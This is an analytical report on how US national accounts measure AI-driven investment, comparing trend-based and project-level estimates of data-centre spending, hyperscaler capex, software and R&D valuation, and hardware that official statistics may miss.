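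The company evidence supports the view that a few hyperscalers drove the growth in business investment. It also makes me more comfortable counting all computer spending, since the companies doing most of the extra buying say what the machines are for. It helps less with software, because Kalyani and Li measure capex and research, and much of the software in the national accounts falls under neither.

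### Other lists and other totals

Patro and Rubinton (2026) give one of the broader estimates in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They count information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data centres, and attribute 39% of real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025 to these categories.

Over those three quarters, information processing equipment and software contributed an average of about 0.8 percentage points to annualised GDP growth of 2.5%. That is about 30% of growth, so research and data centres must account for the remaining nine or so percentage points of the 39%. Because the 39% is a share of GDP growth, its being lower than the 75% above does not mean that the St. Louis economists found a smaller boom.

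The Bank of Italy's shares look more comparable, but they are shares of growth in private fixed investment, which includes housing as well as business investment. Here they are beside the same calculation for business investment alone, both in real terms.

| 2025 | Share of growth in all private fixed investment | Share of growth in business investment |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 107% | 106% |
| Q2 | 102% | 82% |
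| Q3 | 130% | 60% |

Both columns count the same technology spending, but in the third quarter its share rises in the first column and falls in the second, because only the first total includes housing, which was shrinking. Technology's share of growth in business investment alone fell by almost half between the first quarter and the third, as spending on other equipment and research picked up.

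## Separating data centres from ordinary computer purchases

Analysts have tried to separate data-centre servers from the other machines in BEA's computer line by subtracting a past trend, by adding up individual building projects, and by using the spending that technology companies report to investors. The first two methods suggest that data centres accounted for about 40% of the growth in business investment in 2025, slightly less than the 44% for all computers. The company figures are much larger because they cover the whole world and include other spending, such as warehouses.

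### Subtracting a trend

Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, treat any spending on computers above its earlier trend as spending on data centres. All five economists work at the Federal Reserve Board, which oversees the US central bank. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Take BEA's quarterly figures for spending on computers and peripheral equipment, in current dollars.
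2. Fit a straight line to the figures for 2015 to 2022 and extend it to the present.
3. Subtract the line from actual spending and treat the difference as data-centre equipment.
4. Add BEA's figure for spending on data-centre buildings.

They end the trend in 2022 because spending on data-centre buildings started to climb in 2023.

For FRED's computer series, the line rises by $2.1 billion a quarter and reaches $185 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Companies spent $406 billion, which is $222 billion above the line. All figures are at annual rates.

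The result depends on which years set the trend. Spending on computers barely changed in 2015 and 2016, but rose from $115 billion at the start of 2020 to $164 billion in the third quarter of 2022, while many people were working from home. A trend line through the pandemic years is therefore much steeper than one through the years before. The table shows the excess over the trend, in billions of dollars, for three choices of years.

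| Years used for the trend | Trend in Q2 2026 | Excess in Q4 2024 | Excess in Q4 2025 | Excess in Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2022 | 185 | 14 | 145 | 222 |
| 2015–2019 | 157 | 37 | 171 | 249 |
| 2020–2022 | 224 | −14 | 109 | 182 |

The excess in the second quarter of 2026 could be from $182 billion to $249 billion, depending on the baseline. But its growth hardly depends on the baseline, because even the steepest of the three baselines rises by only $16 billion a year, while actual spending on computers rose by $139 billion during 2025. The excess rose by $131 billion, $134 billion or $123 billion that year, which is 41%, 42% or 39% of the $318 billion growth in business investment. Including data-centre buildings would add about three percentage points to each share.

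The choice of baseline matters less for estimating how much data centres contributed to growth in business investment than for estimating how much companies spend on them. Percentage growth in the excess over the baseline is a bad measure, though, because the starting amount is so small. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, the excess grew by about 145% with the 2015–2019 trend as the baseline and almost 300% with the 2020–2022 trend.

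Brandsaas and colleagues tried ending the trend in 2021 or 2023 and got similar lines. A more serious problem is that companies spent less on computers than the 2015–2022 trend in every quarter of 2023, with a shortfall of $16 billion in the third quarter. The method therefore implies that data centres bought a negative amount of equipment, though they were certainly buying servers. Other companies had probably bought their laptops early in the pandemic and didn't need new ones yet. If they replaced those laptops in 2025, the method would count some of the replacements as data-centre equipment.

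The trend also includes data-centre spending, because cloud companies were already filling buildings with servers from 2015 to 2022. Subtracting the trend therefore removes a continuation of that spending along with the laptops. The excess is closer to the extra spending since the boom began than to all spending on data-centre equipment. That suits a question about the AI boom, but it underestimates total spending on data centres.

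Brandsaas and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out specialised data-centre software and equipment that companies assemble for themselves. Soto, Thieu and Allen, three Federal Reserve economists, warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) that such estimates may also become less reliable over time, as other trends affect what spending would have been without AI. For example, a trend line drawn through 2022 can't show whether companies would have bought more laptops in 2026 because of a new operating system, or fewer because of higher prices.

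### Epoch AI's version

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, uses the same years but projects computer spending as a share of GDP instead of in dollars. It attributes growth above that trend to AI. Its baseline rises with the economy, including inflation, which makes more sense over a long period than adding the same number of dollars every year. So far, the difference should be small. If GDP in current dollars grows 5% a year, a constant share adds about $9 billion a year to a $180 billion baseline, compared with $8.4 billion for the straight line.

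Epoch AI adds data-centre construction and its own estimate of networking equipment, the switches that connect servers. It does not use BEA's communication equipment line because that line also includes telecoms and office networks, and AI-related purchases are too small a part of it to show up clearly.

To estimate networking spending, Epoch AI takes the data-centre switch revenue of Arista, a switch maker, and divides it by the company's 19% share of the world market, which gives a market of about $36 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025. It assumes that 70% of those sales, or about $25 billion, are in the United States, and adds an estimate for a separate kind of network that Nvidia sells. Each of these shares comes from a market research firm or a rough assumption, so the total could easily be wrong by several billion dollars, but that is small compared with an excess of more than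 $100 billion in computers.

Epoch AI also checks the computer figures against two other measures. Since mid-2023, growth in computer investment has closely tracked net US imports of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems. It has also tracked growth in revenue from US customers at Nvidia, the largest supplier of those chips.

These checks are good evidence that AI hardware, not office laptops, caused the rise. They are weaker evidence of the exact amount, because two series can grow together while one is consistently larger than the other. Nvidia's American customers can also install the chips abroad, which would raise Nvidia's US revenue but not US investment.

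### Adding up building projects

Brandsaas and colleagues also estimated data-centre investment from the bottom up, without BEA's computer line, using records from Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building projects from the planning stage onwards. The project values seem to include the equipment as well as the building. The economists checked this by looking up the reported costs of the largest recent projects.

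The value of plans for new data centres averaged about $7 billion a year from 2019 to 2022, reached almost $300 billion in 2024 and passed $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Most of these projects had not broken ground by September 2025, when the data end, so the economists had to estimate how many would go ahead, when they would start and how quickly developers would spend the money.

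Brandsaas and colleagues looked at about 1,700 earlier projects, 33% of which were abandoned before construction. They counted a project as abandoned if it stayed in planning for four years, because about 95% of the projects that do start have started by then. The projects that went ahead took an average of 11 months to get from plan to construction, although half started within six months.

Construction time depends on the size of the project:

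months of construction = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(value in billions of dollars)

The economists assume that developers spread their spending evenly over those months:

spending per month = value ÷ months of construction

A $1 billion data centre takes about 19 months to build, so it adds $52 million a month to investment. A $10 billion campus takes about 24 months and adds $415 million a month, or $5 billion at an annual rate. The national total is the sum of monthly spending on all projects under construction.

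Assuming that developers spend evenly over the course of a project is a compromise. The Census Bureau estimates that developers of very large buildings typically spend about half the construction money in the first year and 90% by the end of the second. But data centre developers install servers, which cost more than the building, late in the project.

Brandsaas and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations to show how uncertain the total was. For each one, they drew an abandonment rate and a planning time from narrow ranges around the historical averages, then randomly chose which projects to treat as abandoned. The simulations averaged about $60 billion at an annual rate in the fourth quarter of 2024, $180 billion a year later and $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026. For the second quarter of 2026, 5% of the simulations gave a figure below about $240 billion and 5% gave one above about $450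 billion.

The increase from $60 billion to $180 billion during 2025 equals 38% of the growth in business investment, close to the trend method's 39% to 42%. The increase would have added about 0.4 percentage points to growth in current-dollar GDP, before allowing for the economists' assumption that only 44% of the spending is domestic.

The agreement between the methods is reassuring because the planned values come from developers, while the computer investment figures come from BEA. The sources are not fully independent, however, because the Census Bureau selects projects for its construction survey from Dodge's records, and BEA uses that survey to measure investment in buildings.

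Most of the range in the simulations comes from a few giant projects, such as Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI and its partners. Each goes ahead in about two-thirds of the simulations. Total investment is much lower in simulations where developers abandon the largest projects, so the results form two clusters.

The true uncertainty was probably larger than this range. The simulated abandonment rate varies by only about one percentage point around 33%, but the actual rate has varied from about 20% to 45% between years. Developers in the simulations also decide independently, whereas in a real downturn many would cancel at once because they had all become less optimistic about AI. Brandsaas and colleagues calculate that a 45% abandonment rate would lower average investment by 18%, which would reduce the $370 billion to about $300 billion.

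The historical projects are also a poor guide to the current ones. They averaged $100 million in value, while the plans from 2025 averaged almost $2 billion. Only 48 projects worth more than $250 million had both a recorded start and finish. Slow projects are the least likely to have finished before the data end, so those 48 may make construction look faster than it is.

### How the forecast turned out

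BEA has since published computer spending for the second quarter of 2026, so we can test the forecast using the trend method. Computer spending was $222 billion above its 2015–2022 trend. The other part is spending on buildings, which has to be calculated.

The main tables in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) include data centres in private offices rather than listing them separately. Spending on private offices reached an annual rate of $145.6 billion in September, up from $115.2 billion in May. According to Peck's *Data center boom stays red-hot* (2026), data centres now account for more than two-thirds of that category, compared with 11% before the pandemic, and spending on them rose 8% in October to $105.2 billion, 93.9% more than a year before.

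Those growth rates imply spending of about $97 billion in September. Obando (2026), in *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September*, reports that spending had grown at a 217% annualised rate since May, which implies about $66 billion in May. The second-quarter average was therefore probably between $65 billion and $70 billion.

Electrical Marketing's earlier report, *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* (2026), gives a much lower figure, Census's original April estimate of $50.7 billion. Developers are unlikely to have increased their spending by 30% in one month, so most of the difference must come from Census revising its spring estimates upwards.

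Adding buildings to the excess in computers gives these totals, in billions of dollars at annual rates.

| | Forecast (average of simulations) | Trend method, later data |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 180 | about 200 |
| Q2 2026 | 370 | about 290 |

Investment was above the forecast at the end of 2025 but well below it two quarters later. It rose by about $90 billion over those two quarters, less than half the $190 billion that Brandsaas and colleagues predicted. The $290 billion total is still inside the simulated range, as are the totals with the other two baselines, about $250 billion and $315 billion.

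Part of the shortfall is probably a delay. Large projects in the Dodge records took an average of 15 months to reach construction, but the simulations assumed 11 months for projects of every size. The difference was not statistically significant in this small sample, but large projects account for most of the spending, so even a few months would matter. The even-spending formula may also have recorded spending too early. For a $10 billion campus, it records $5 billion at an annual rate from the first month of construction, whereas BEA records the servers when the company buys them, perhaps a year later.

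Builders have also run into shortages. In a Construction Dive (2026) market survey, Brennan Church of the data-centre developer Hut 8 said that major electrical equipment often takes 40 to 60 weeks or more to arrive. Without it, a finished building has no power, and a company has little reason to buy servers for it. Brandsaas and colleagues had warned that such shortages could delay spending.

Third-quarter spending is consistent with a delay. If computer spending rose by $120 billion to $130 billion over the first three quarters, as figures from Inside the Suits suggest, the excess by then was about $260 billion. Adding about $90 billion for buildings, based on Census data, gives a total of around $350 billion. This rough estimate suggests that investment came close to the $370 billion forecast, but a quarter late. More abandoned projects could also explain some of the shortfall, and national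 totals don't distinguish cancelled projects from late ones.

Counts of planned projects are a worse guide to spending than the Dodge method. Construction Dive found that the number of planned data centres rose 203% between March and August 2026, using data from the research company Cleanview. In that count, a small site has the same weight as one that uses as much power as a city. The March and August figures also came from different versions of Cleanview's data, and Construction Dive could not confirm whether both versions classified some projects the same way.

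The forecasts for later periods rely more on guesses about plans that developers had not yet made. For the last quarter of 2026, Brandsaas and colleagues' average is $413 billion if new plans fall to a quarter of their recent pace and $526 billion if that pace doubles. For the last quarter of 2027, the range is about $360 billion to $930 billion.

### What the largest companies report

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company reports spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lasting assets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and 84% more than a year before. These four companies are the largest hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. Their planned capex for 2026 has risen since January.

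| | 2026 capex expected in January | 2026 capex expected in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Totals like these don't match the US GDP figures that journalists often set them beside. The growth rates imply that the four companies spent about $172 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $690 billion at an annual rate. That is more than twice the roughly $290 billion that the trend method gives for data-centre investment by all companies in the United States.

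Some of the gap comes from sites abroad, since capex is a worldwide figure. Epoch AI uses 70% as the approximate US share for hyperscalers. That share of the $690 billion is about $480 billion, still much more than $290 billion.

Capex also pays for things unrelated to AI. Amazon, the largest spender, has a huge network of warehouses and delivery centres. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the total original cost of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. That figure covers everything Amazon still owns, including assets bought years ago, so it doesn't measure how much of this year's $220 billion is for data centres. The current share must be higher, since Amazon told investors in 2025 that most of its new capex was going to its cloud business.

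Another part of the gap comes from the trend method, which subtracts the servers that these companies would have bought if spending had continued on its pre-2023 trend. The method also leaves out switches and power equipment. Capex includes all of these, as well as land purchases, which don't count towards GDP.

Leasing, by contrast, could make hyperscalers' capex understate spending on AI infrastructure more and more over time, Soto and colleagues warn, because hyperscalers increasingly rent data centres from other companies. When a developer builds a data centre and rents it to Microsoft, BEA counts the construction as business investment, but it may not appear in Microsoft's capex. Adding the developer's spending to hyperscalers' capex could count the same building twice, because some long leases already count as capex for the tenant.

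Leases can also affect when spending is recorded. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. This suggests that some leased data centres enter Microsoft's capex when the owner hands them over, perhaps long after BEA has counted the construction.

Companies' financial years also differ. Microsoft's runs from July to June, so its accounts for the 2026 financial year cover the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta use calendar years, while the financial year of Oracle, another large builder of data centres, ends in May. Comparing capex with GDP therefore requires adding up the companies' quarterly figures for the same months instead of using their published annual totals.

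Estimates also differ in what they count as data-centre spending. Construction Dive cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that large hyperscalers will spend $697 billion on data centres in 2026, less than the $720 billion to $740 billion that the four largest expect to spend in total.

Capex still helps show where spending is heading. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so their forecasts leave at most about $225 billion for the last quarter. That would be at most about 7% more than in the third quarter, when spending rose 22%. The slowdown could mean that demand for new data centres is levelling off, but Microsoft's late deliveries would produce the same pattern.

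## Counting software, research and data

BEA can track servers from the port to the data centre through customs records and sales figures. But much of the country's software and research is never sold outside the company that made it, so BEA has to estimate its value without a sale price. Software investment averaged about $755 billion in 2025, 2.8 times the $271 billion spent on computers. AI is harder to identify in software and research than anywhere else in business investment, because even a perfect record of what a company spent on programmers would not show which of them were working on AI.

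### How BEA values software

BEA divides software into prepackaged (sold in a standard form, like an office suite), custom (written for one customer) and own-account (written by a company's staff for its own use).

BEA calculates business investment in prepackaged and custom software by taking software companies' revenue from Census Bureau data, adding imports, and subtracting exports and purchases by households and governments. Investment in prepackaged software was $334.6 billion in 2024, according to DBnomics' *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products by Type* (2025), a little under half of all software investment.

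Own-account software has no sale price, so BEA adds up what it cost to make. It starts with the number of programmers and their pay, counts only the share of their time spent on new software, and adds an allowance for overheads.

When software is valued at cost, using AI to write code faster doesn't raise recorded investment and can lower it. If a bank's programmers use AI to write a program in half the time, the program costs about half as much, and BEA records about half as much investment. If they write twice as many programs in the same hours, the recorded dollars don't change, and in both cases only the price index could correct for the faster coding.

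*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, by BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), works through some simple cases. A telecommunications company that pays $100 for an AI customer-service program adds $100 to software investment and to GDP. If it develops the program in-house, BEA might record $50 of research and $50 of software, and GDP again rises by $100. In a third case, a software company pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months, then sells a custom program for $100. Only the $100 counts as investment, because the $25 is an intermediate input.

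Much of what AI companies sell to businesses resembles that $25 licence, because a monthly chatbot subscription or a fee per query doesn't buy an asset that lasts more than a year. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that firms producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output, which is its total sales, including sales to other businesses. These firms' sales can grow very fast with little direct effect on software investment.

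### Research, and the surveys behind it

Research covers basic research, applied research and development, according to *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* (2020). *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* explains that BEA has counted it as investment only since 2013. Before then, BEA treated it as a current expense, like electricity. BEA made the same change for software in 1999. Both changes raised measured GDP, though companies' activities stayed the same.

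BEA's research figures come mainly from three annual surveys by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds science. Because the surveys are annual, BEA has to project quarterly research spending from partial evidence and revise it later. For example, BEA reported 7.5% growth in research for the third quarter of 2026 before the year had ended and its spending could be surveyed.

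The surveys also measure AI research poorly. NSF first asked companies about it in its 2019 business survey, and 2,590 reported some. According to Highfill and colleagues, NSF has not asked consistently since, so there is no annual series to compare with the data-centre figures.

BEA also counts software development under software rather than research, as a note in its *Relation of Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2016) explains. This avoids counting the same programmers twice. But an AI model is both a product of research and a piece of software, and BEA measures the two categories with different methods.

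### One training run

An AI lab trains a new model by adjusting it on large amounts of data until it performs well. A lab might pay its researchers $20 million for this work and rent $80 million of computing from a cloud company. Renting is common. Carollo and colleagues note that labs build, buy or lease their computing, and use it for many small experiments as well as the final training run.

The rented computing is an intermediate input for the lab, and it stays one under every treatment below. BEA calculates what each company adds to GDP, its value added, like this:

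value added = output − intermediate inputs

The lab has not sold anything yet. Its only output is the asset it has made for itself, so the effect on GDP depends on how BEA values that asset. The table shows four possibilities, in millions of dollars.

| How the run enters the accounts | Investment (the lab's output) | Lab's value added | Cloud company and its suppliers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
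| All costs count as research | 100 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| In-house software, valued at twice staff pay | 40 | −40 | 80 | 40 |
| Only staff pay counts as research | 20 | −60 | 80 | 20 |
| Nothing counts as investment | 0 | −80 | 80 | 0 |

The first row applies if the lab reports the computing to NSF as a research cost. The second could apply if BEA treats the run as software development. BEA's estimate starts from pay and adds overheads suited to ordinary programmers, who don't need $4 of computing for every $1 of salary. The doubling is invented for the example. The third row applies if the lab's accountants file the rental under general cloud costs. The last row shows how the national accounts would have treated the whole run before 1999.

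The first row gives a higher total over the model's whole life, not just an earlier one, because later sales of access to the model enter GDP the same way in all four rows. The total stays higher because GDP is gross, meaning that it doesn't subtract the wearing out of assets. A model that rivals overtake in eighteen months adds as much in the year of training as one that lasts a decade.

The cloud company's servers also counted as equipment investment when it bought them. In the first row, the same machines therefore raise investment twice, first as equipment and then, over several years, as rent counted as research investment. This follows the ordinary rules for research equipment, but an "AI spending" total that adds research to computers includes some of the same computing power twice.

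In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that the computing used for AI research and training in the US was worth about $45 billion in 2024 and $110 billion in 2025. The $64 billion increase equals about a fifth of the $318 billion rise in business investment from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025.

An increase of that size is hard to find in the research line. In the first half of 2025, all research, including drug trials, added about 0.09 percentage points to annualised GDP growth, or roughly $27 billion a year. Either the accounts recorded most of the extra computing as software or they missed much of it. Later surveys may capture some of whatever they missed. Korinek and McKelvey's figure is also uncertain, since it assumes that research and training use half of all AI computing.

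### Crediting all software to AI, or none

Most analysts either include the whole software line or leave it out. For 2025, AI's share of the growth in business investment, in current dollars, is 53% or 75% depending on that choice.

Software investment was already growing before 2025, so the 75% share looks too high. In 2024, real investment grew 8.4% in prepackaged software, 5.1% in custom and 5.4% in own-account, according to DBnomics, or about 7% overall. If software had grown 7% again in 2025, it would have risen by $50 billion. It rose by $71 billion, and counting only the extra $21 billion or so gives a share of about 60%. This estimate applies a real growth rate to dollar figures, but software prices changed little enough in 2025 for a rough calculation.

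The 60% estimate also has problems. Some of the growth in 2024 was already due to AI, so the 7% baseline is too high and the extra $21 billion is too low. But some of that $21 billion may be unrelated to AI.

Counting any training runs missing from the accounts would raise AI's share of investment growth. If the accounts had left out the whole $64 billion increase in research and training computing, adding it to both AI spending and total business investment would raise the share from 60% to about two-thirds. So the all-or-nothing range of 53% to 75% is wider than it needs to be, and for 2025 the low 60s seems a better guess than either end. Crediting no software to AI is probably a smaller mistake than crediting all of it.

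### BEA's work on AI production

BEA would like to replace such guesses with a satellite account, a supplementary set of tables that regroups official figures around one subject. It already has them for tourism and the digital economy, among others. Highfill and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Choose the product categories that belong to the subject.
2. Estimate what part of each category is relevant.
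3. Trace that part through the tables that link products to industries, which gives its contribution to GDP, jobs and pay.

The second step is the obstacle for AI because BEA's tables list thousands of products but have no category just for AI. They combine AI-related chips, software, computer services and research with non-AI production.

The outside data sources that might isolate AI all have drawbacks. Trade statistics combine AI chips with other chips. The accounts of a large chip maker such as Nvidia may not separate US from foreign production. Wage data cover some relevant occupations, such as data scientists, but they also do other work, so Highfill and colleagues suggest using their pay as an upper limit. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak repeated in an April 2026 policy brief that changing government surveys to isolate AI would take many years.

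BEA has nevertheless promised some statistics sooner. In June, its director, Arora (2026), announced experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy "this year", covering data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use, among other things. This scope is wider than in the 2025 paper, where Highfill and colleagues said only that one could argue for including data centres. In late November, BEA still listed the statistics as planned, but now as statistics on "super intelligence", because an executive order of September 29 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch.

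Even once published, the statistics won't directly give AI's share of investment growth, because they measure US production. They leave out imported servers, which count as investment, and they also include chatbot subscriptions, which aren't investment. They would help most with software and research, where a count of what AI developers produce would show how much of each category to attribute to AI.

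The UK's Office for National Statistics is compiling a thematic account of AI, described in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. Brookings' *Counting AI* recommends starting with an index of how intensively each sector and region uses AI, based on surveys and usage data from AI providers, and later reforming the national accounts to show AI capital and services separately.

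### Data as an asset

AI developers also need data, which the accounts treat inconsistently. A database counts as an asset if a company buys it from another company, but not if the company compiles it for itself. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook, recommends counting in-house databases as investment too. BEA follows the rulebook "to the extent feasible", according to its *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021).

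*The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026) estimates how counting data as investment would change past growth. It values in-house data at the cost of planning, recording, digitising, organising and storing it. It excludes the cost of analysing the data, and data that are only a by-product of other work. Here are its estimates of average annual contributions to GDP growth from 2002 to 2024, in percentage points.

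| | Published accounts | With in-house data as an asset |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.964 | 1.076 |
| Labour | 0.610 | 0.594 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.629 | 0.605 |
| GDP growth | 2.203 | 2.275 |

Counting data raises growth by 0.071 percentage points a year, about 3% of the published rate. It also raises the contribution of information technology capital by about a third, from 0.380 to 0.513 points. The contributions of labour and older kinds of capital fall because part of the income that the published accounts credit to them goes to data instead.

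Counting data as investment would change GDP modestly, and the change has little to do with the AI boom. Growth increases most in company head offices, finance, professional services and education. Samuels and colleagues attribute the smaller increases in computer manufacturing and software publishing to those industries having built up their data earlier. Data's share of all capital services fell from a peak of 8.6% in 2022 to 8.0% in 2024, so there is no sign of a surge after ChatGPT.

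The definition also excludes data that companies use in research, so text that a lab collects for a training run would still count as part of the lab's research costs. The new asset would therefore not help fix the problem of the missing training runs.

### What "AI GDP" measures

Korinek and McKelvey try to measure the whole AI sector. They convert the electricity that AI data centres use into hours of work for each type of chip, then multiply the hours by the lowest contract price for renting that chip. This gives $219 billion of AI computing in the US in 2025, up from $90 billion in 2024. Growth rates are much higher after they adjust for quality.

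| | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 142% |
| Physical computing power | 214% |
| Training output, adjusted for quality | 788% |
| Inference output, adjusted for quality | 3,754% |
| AI production, adjusted for quality | 2,271% |

Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. To adjust it for quality, Korinek and McKelvey track the lowest price for a given level of test performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models. The price of a fixed amount of text fell about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as much text. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, which reduces the gain to roughly 16 times. Spending rose to 2.4 times its previous level, and multiplying this by 16 gives about 39 times, which matches the 3,754% growth in the table apart from rounding.

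One estimate of AI training output multiplies the growth in physical computing by the gains from better algorithms, which cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds a year. By this estimate, training output is about nine times as large as in 2024.

The headline growth figure of 2,271% is the simple average of 3,754% and 788%, which assumes that training and inference each take half of the computing. If inference took a third instead, the figure would be about 1,780%. Using the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives the faster one less influence, would produce about 1,750%. Growth would still be extraordinary under either alternative, but about 500 percentage points lower.

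"AI GDP" is a related but separate measure. Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island that buys electricity and labour from the human economy. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it buys. For 2025, it is $251 billion, which is $110 billion of training plus $164 billion of AI services, minus $23 billion for electricity and labour. AI GDP grew 145% in current dollars and equals about 0.8% of US GDP.

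In quality-adjusted terms, AI GDP grew about 2,660%. The same calculation puts it at $31 trillion in 2025, in 2023 dollars, up from $42 billion in 2023, which would make the island's economy about as large as the US economy. That is what 2025's AI output would have cost at something like 2023 prices, but nobody would have bought that much at those prices. People use so much AI partly because it has become cheap, and they use some of it on tasks worth very little.

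Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. Their price series also follows the cheapest model at each level of performance, while many customers pay more for the newest model and see a smaller fall in price. And since companies use much of this output to make other things, a 39-fold increase in it need not raise final output nearly as much. If all the quality gains reached final output, they calculate that real GDP growth would have been 4 percentage points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound, and don't claim that mismeasured AI is now large enough to change headline growth much.

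They are more worried about the future. They think GDP missed only a modest amount from better chips and the internet partly because those gains had to pass through people's limited time and attention. AI might replace labour instead of assisting it, so the same error could grow much larger. In a shorter brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) urge statistical agencies to start building AI satellite accounts now. That advice doesn't depend on the 2,271% figure, and their dollar estimates, which need far fewer assumptions, would be the more useful starting point.

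AI GDP is the wrong measure of AI's contribution to business investment. The framework treats chips and data centres as imports to the island, which cancel out, so the $251 billion excludes spending on new data centres. Only the $110 billion of training corresponds to investment as BEA defines it, and that is the part the accounts may be missing.

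## Finding equipment the accounts miss

The national accounts may miss some AI hardware as well as spending on training runs. The largest technology companies buy chips and circuit boards and have servers assembled for their own use, and several economists think BEA doesn't count all of this hardware as investment. If they are right, official figures understate business investment and GDP. The higher estimates put the gap at about 0.4% of GDP, or $120 billion a year, but the evidence for its size is thin.

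### One $100 chip

BEA estimates equipment investment by tracking goods rather than asking companies what they bought. BEA calls this the commodity-flow method in its handbook. For each product, it takes what American factories ship, adds imports and subtracts exports to find how much was available in the country. It then divides that supply among consumers, governments and businesses, and splits the business part into investment and intermediate inputs.

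BEA treats all semiconductors as intermediate inputs. This is normally correct because a server's price includes the cost of its chips. The server counts as investment, so counting the chips separately would count them twice.

The accounts can miss a chip when a company puts it into a server it keeps. Nobody sells that server, so BEA has no shipment to track. The table shows four routes a $100 chip can take into a data centre, assuming assembly costs nothing.

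| How the chip reaches the data centre | Investment recorded | Imports recorded | Effect on recorded GDP | Correct effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a finished server from abroad | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside a server from a US maker that imported the chip | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Imported as a part for the company's own server | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Bought from a US factory for the company's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

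In the third row, BEA subtracts the import but records no investment to offset it, so buying the chip lowers measured GDP by $100. In the fourth, an American factory has made something that never appears in GDP. In both cases, measured investment and GDP are $100 too low.

Many AI chips take a route that avoids the problem. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) describes chips that arrive in the US from Asia, go to Mexico for assembly and come back inside servers. The chip's export cancels its first import, and the finished server counts as both an import and investment, so the result is the same as in the first row. The size of the gap therefore depends on how many servers companies assemble in the US for themselves, and no official series measures that number.

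### An older puzzle about cloud companies

The idea predates the AI boom. In *Own-Account IT Equipment Investment*, a Federal Reserve note, Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2017) asked why official figures showed investment in computers and communication equipment stagnating while cloud companies were spending heavily. The official figure fell from $187 billion in 2007 to $174 billion in 2015, according to the data behind the note (Federal Reserve, 2017). But large American cloud and telecoms companies had raised their capex to roughly $100 billion by 2016, well above its dot-com peak.

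The three economists found signs of uncounted equipment in BEA's input-output tables, which show what each industry buys and sells. In 2015, companies in IT services, including telecoms and software firms, used about $58 billion of electronic components but sold no finished electronics, so they were presumably building equipment for themselves. Counting the components as investment in every year turns the $13 billion fall between 2007 and 2015 into an $18 billion rise, and makes GDP in 2015 about 0.3% higher.

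Industry contacts told Byrne and colleagues that major cloud providers often designed their own servers, paid a contractor to make them and then added essential software. The statistics record the contractor's output in these cases as components, such as circuit boards, and BEA treats it as an intermediate input.

The evidence is indirect. Some of the components were probably spare parts for repairs, which BEA rightly leaves out of investment. Purchases of components also rose faster in telecoms than in cloud services, although cloud companies' capex was growing faster. Byrne and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the difficulty of telling the two kinds of site apart. The puzzle also has explanations that don't involve missing servers. Capex includes spending on foreign sites and on buildings, such as the New York office block that Google bought for $1.9 billion in 2010, and a cloud company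 can do the same work with fewer machines because it keeps them busier.

Byrne and colleagues think their figure is conservative because they value each server at the cost of its parts. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2021) cites an estimate that personal computers sell for about four times the value of their electronic components. That multiple is probably much too high for AI servers, because chips make up most of their price. In an illustration by Epoch AI, a $40,000 chip goes into a server that costs $50,000.

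The effect on growth was much smaller than the effect on the level of GDP. The 2017 note puts it at 0.1 percentage points, but the 2021 chapter puts it at 0.03 percentage points a year. The lower figure fits the data better, since the missing investment rose by only about $31 billion in eight years.

The same distinction matters for the AI boom. If spending on components had kept growing at its earlier pace of 9% a year, it would have reached about $139 billion in 2025, or 0.45% of GDP, but that year's increase would have added only about 0.04 percentage points to GDP growth. Missing servers would substantially change estimates of the boom's contribution to growth only if companies had rapidly started building many more of their own.

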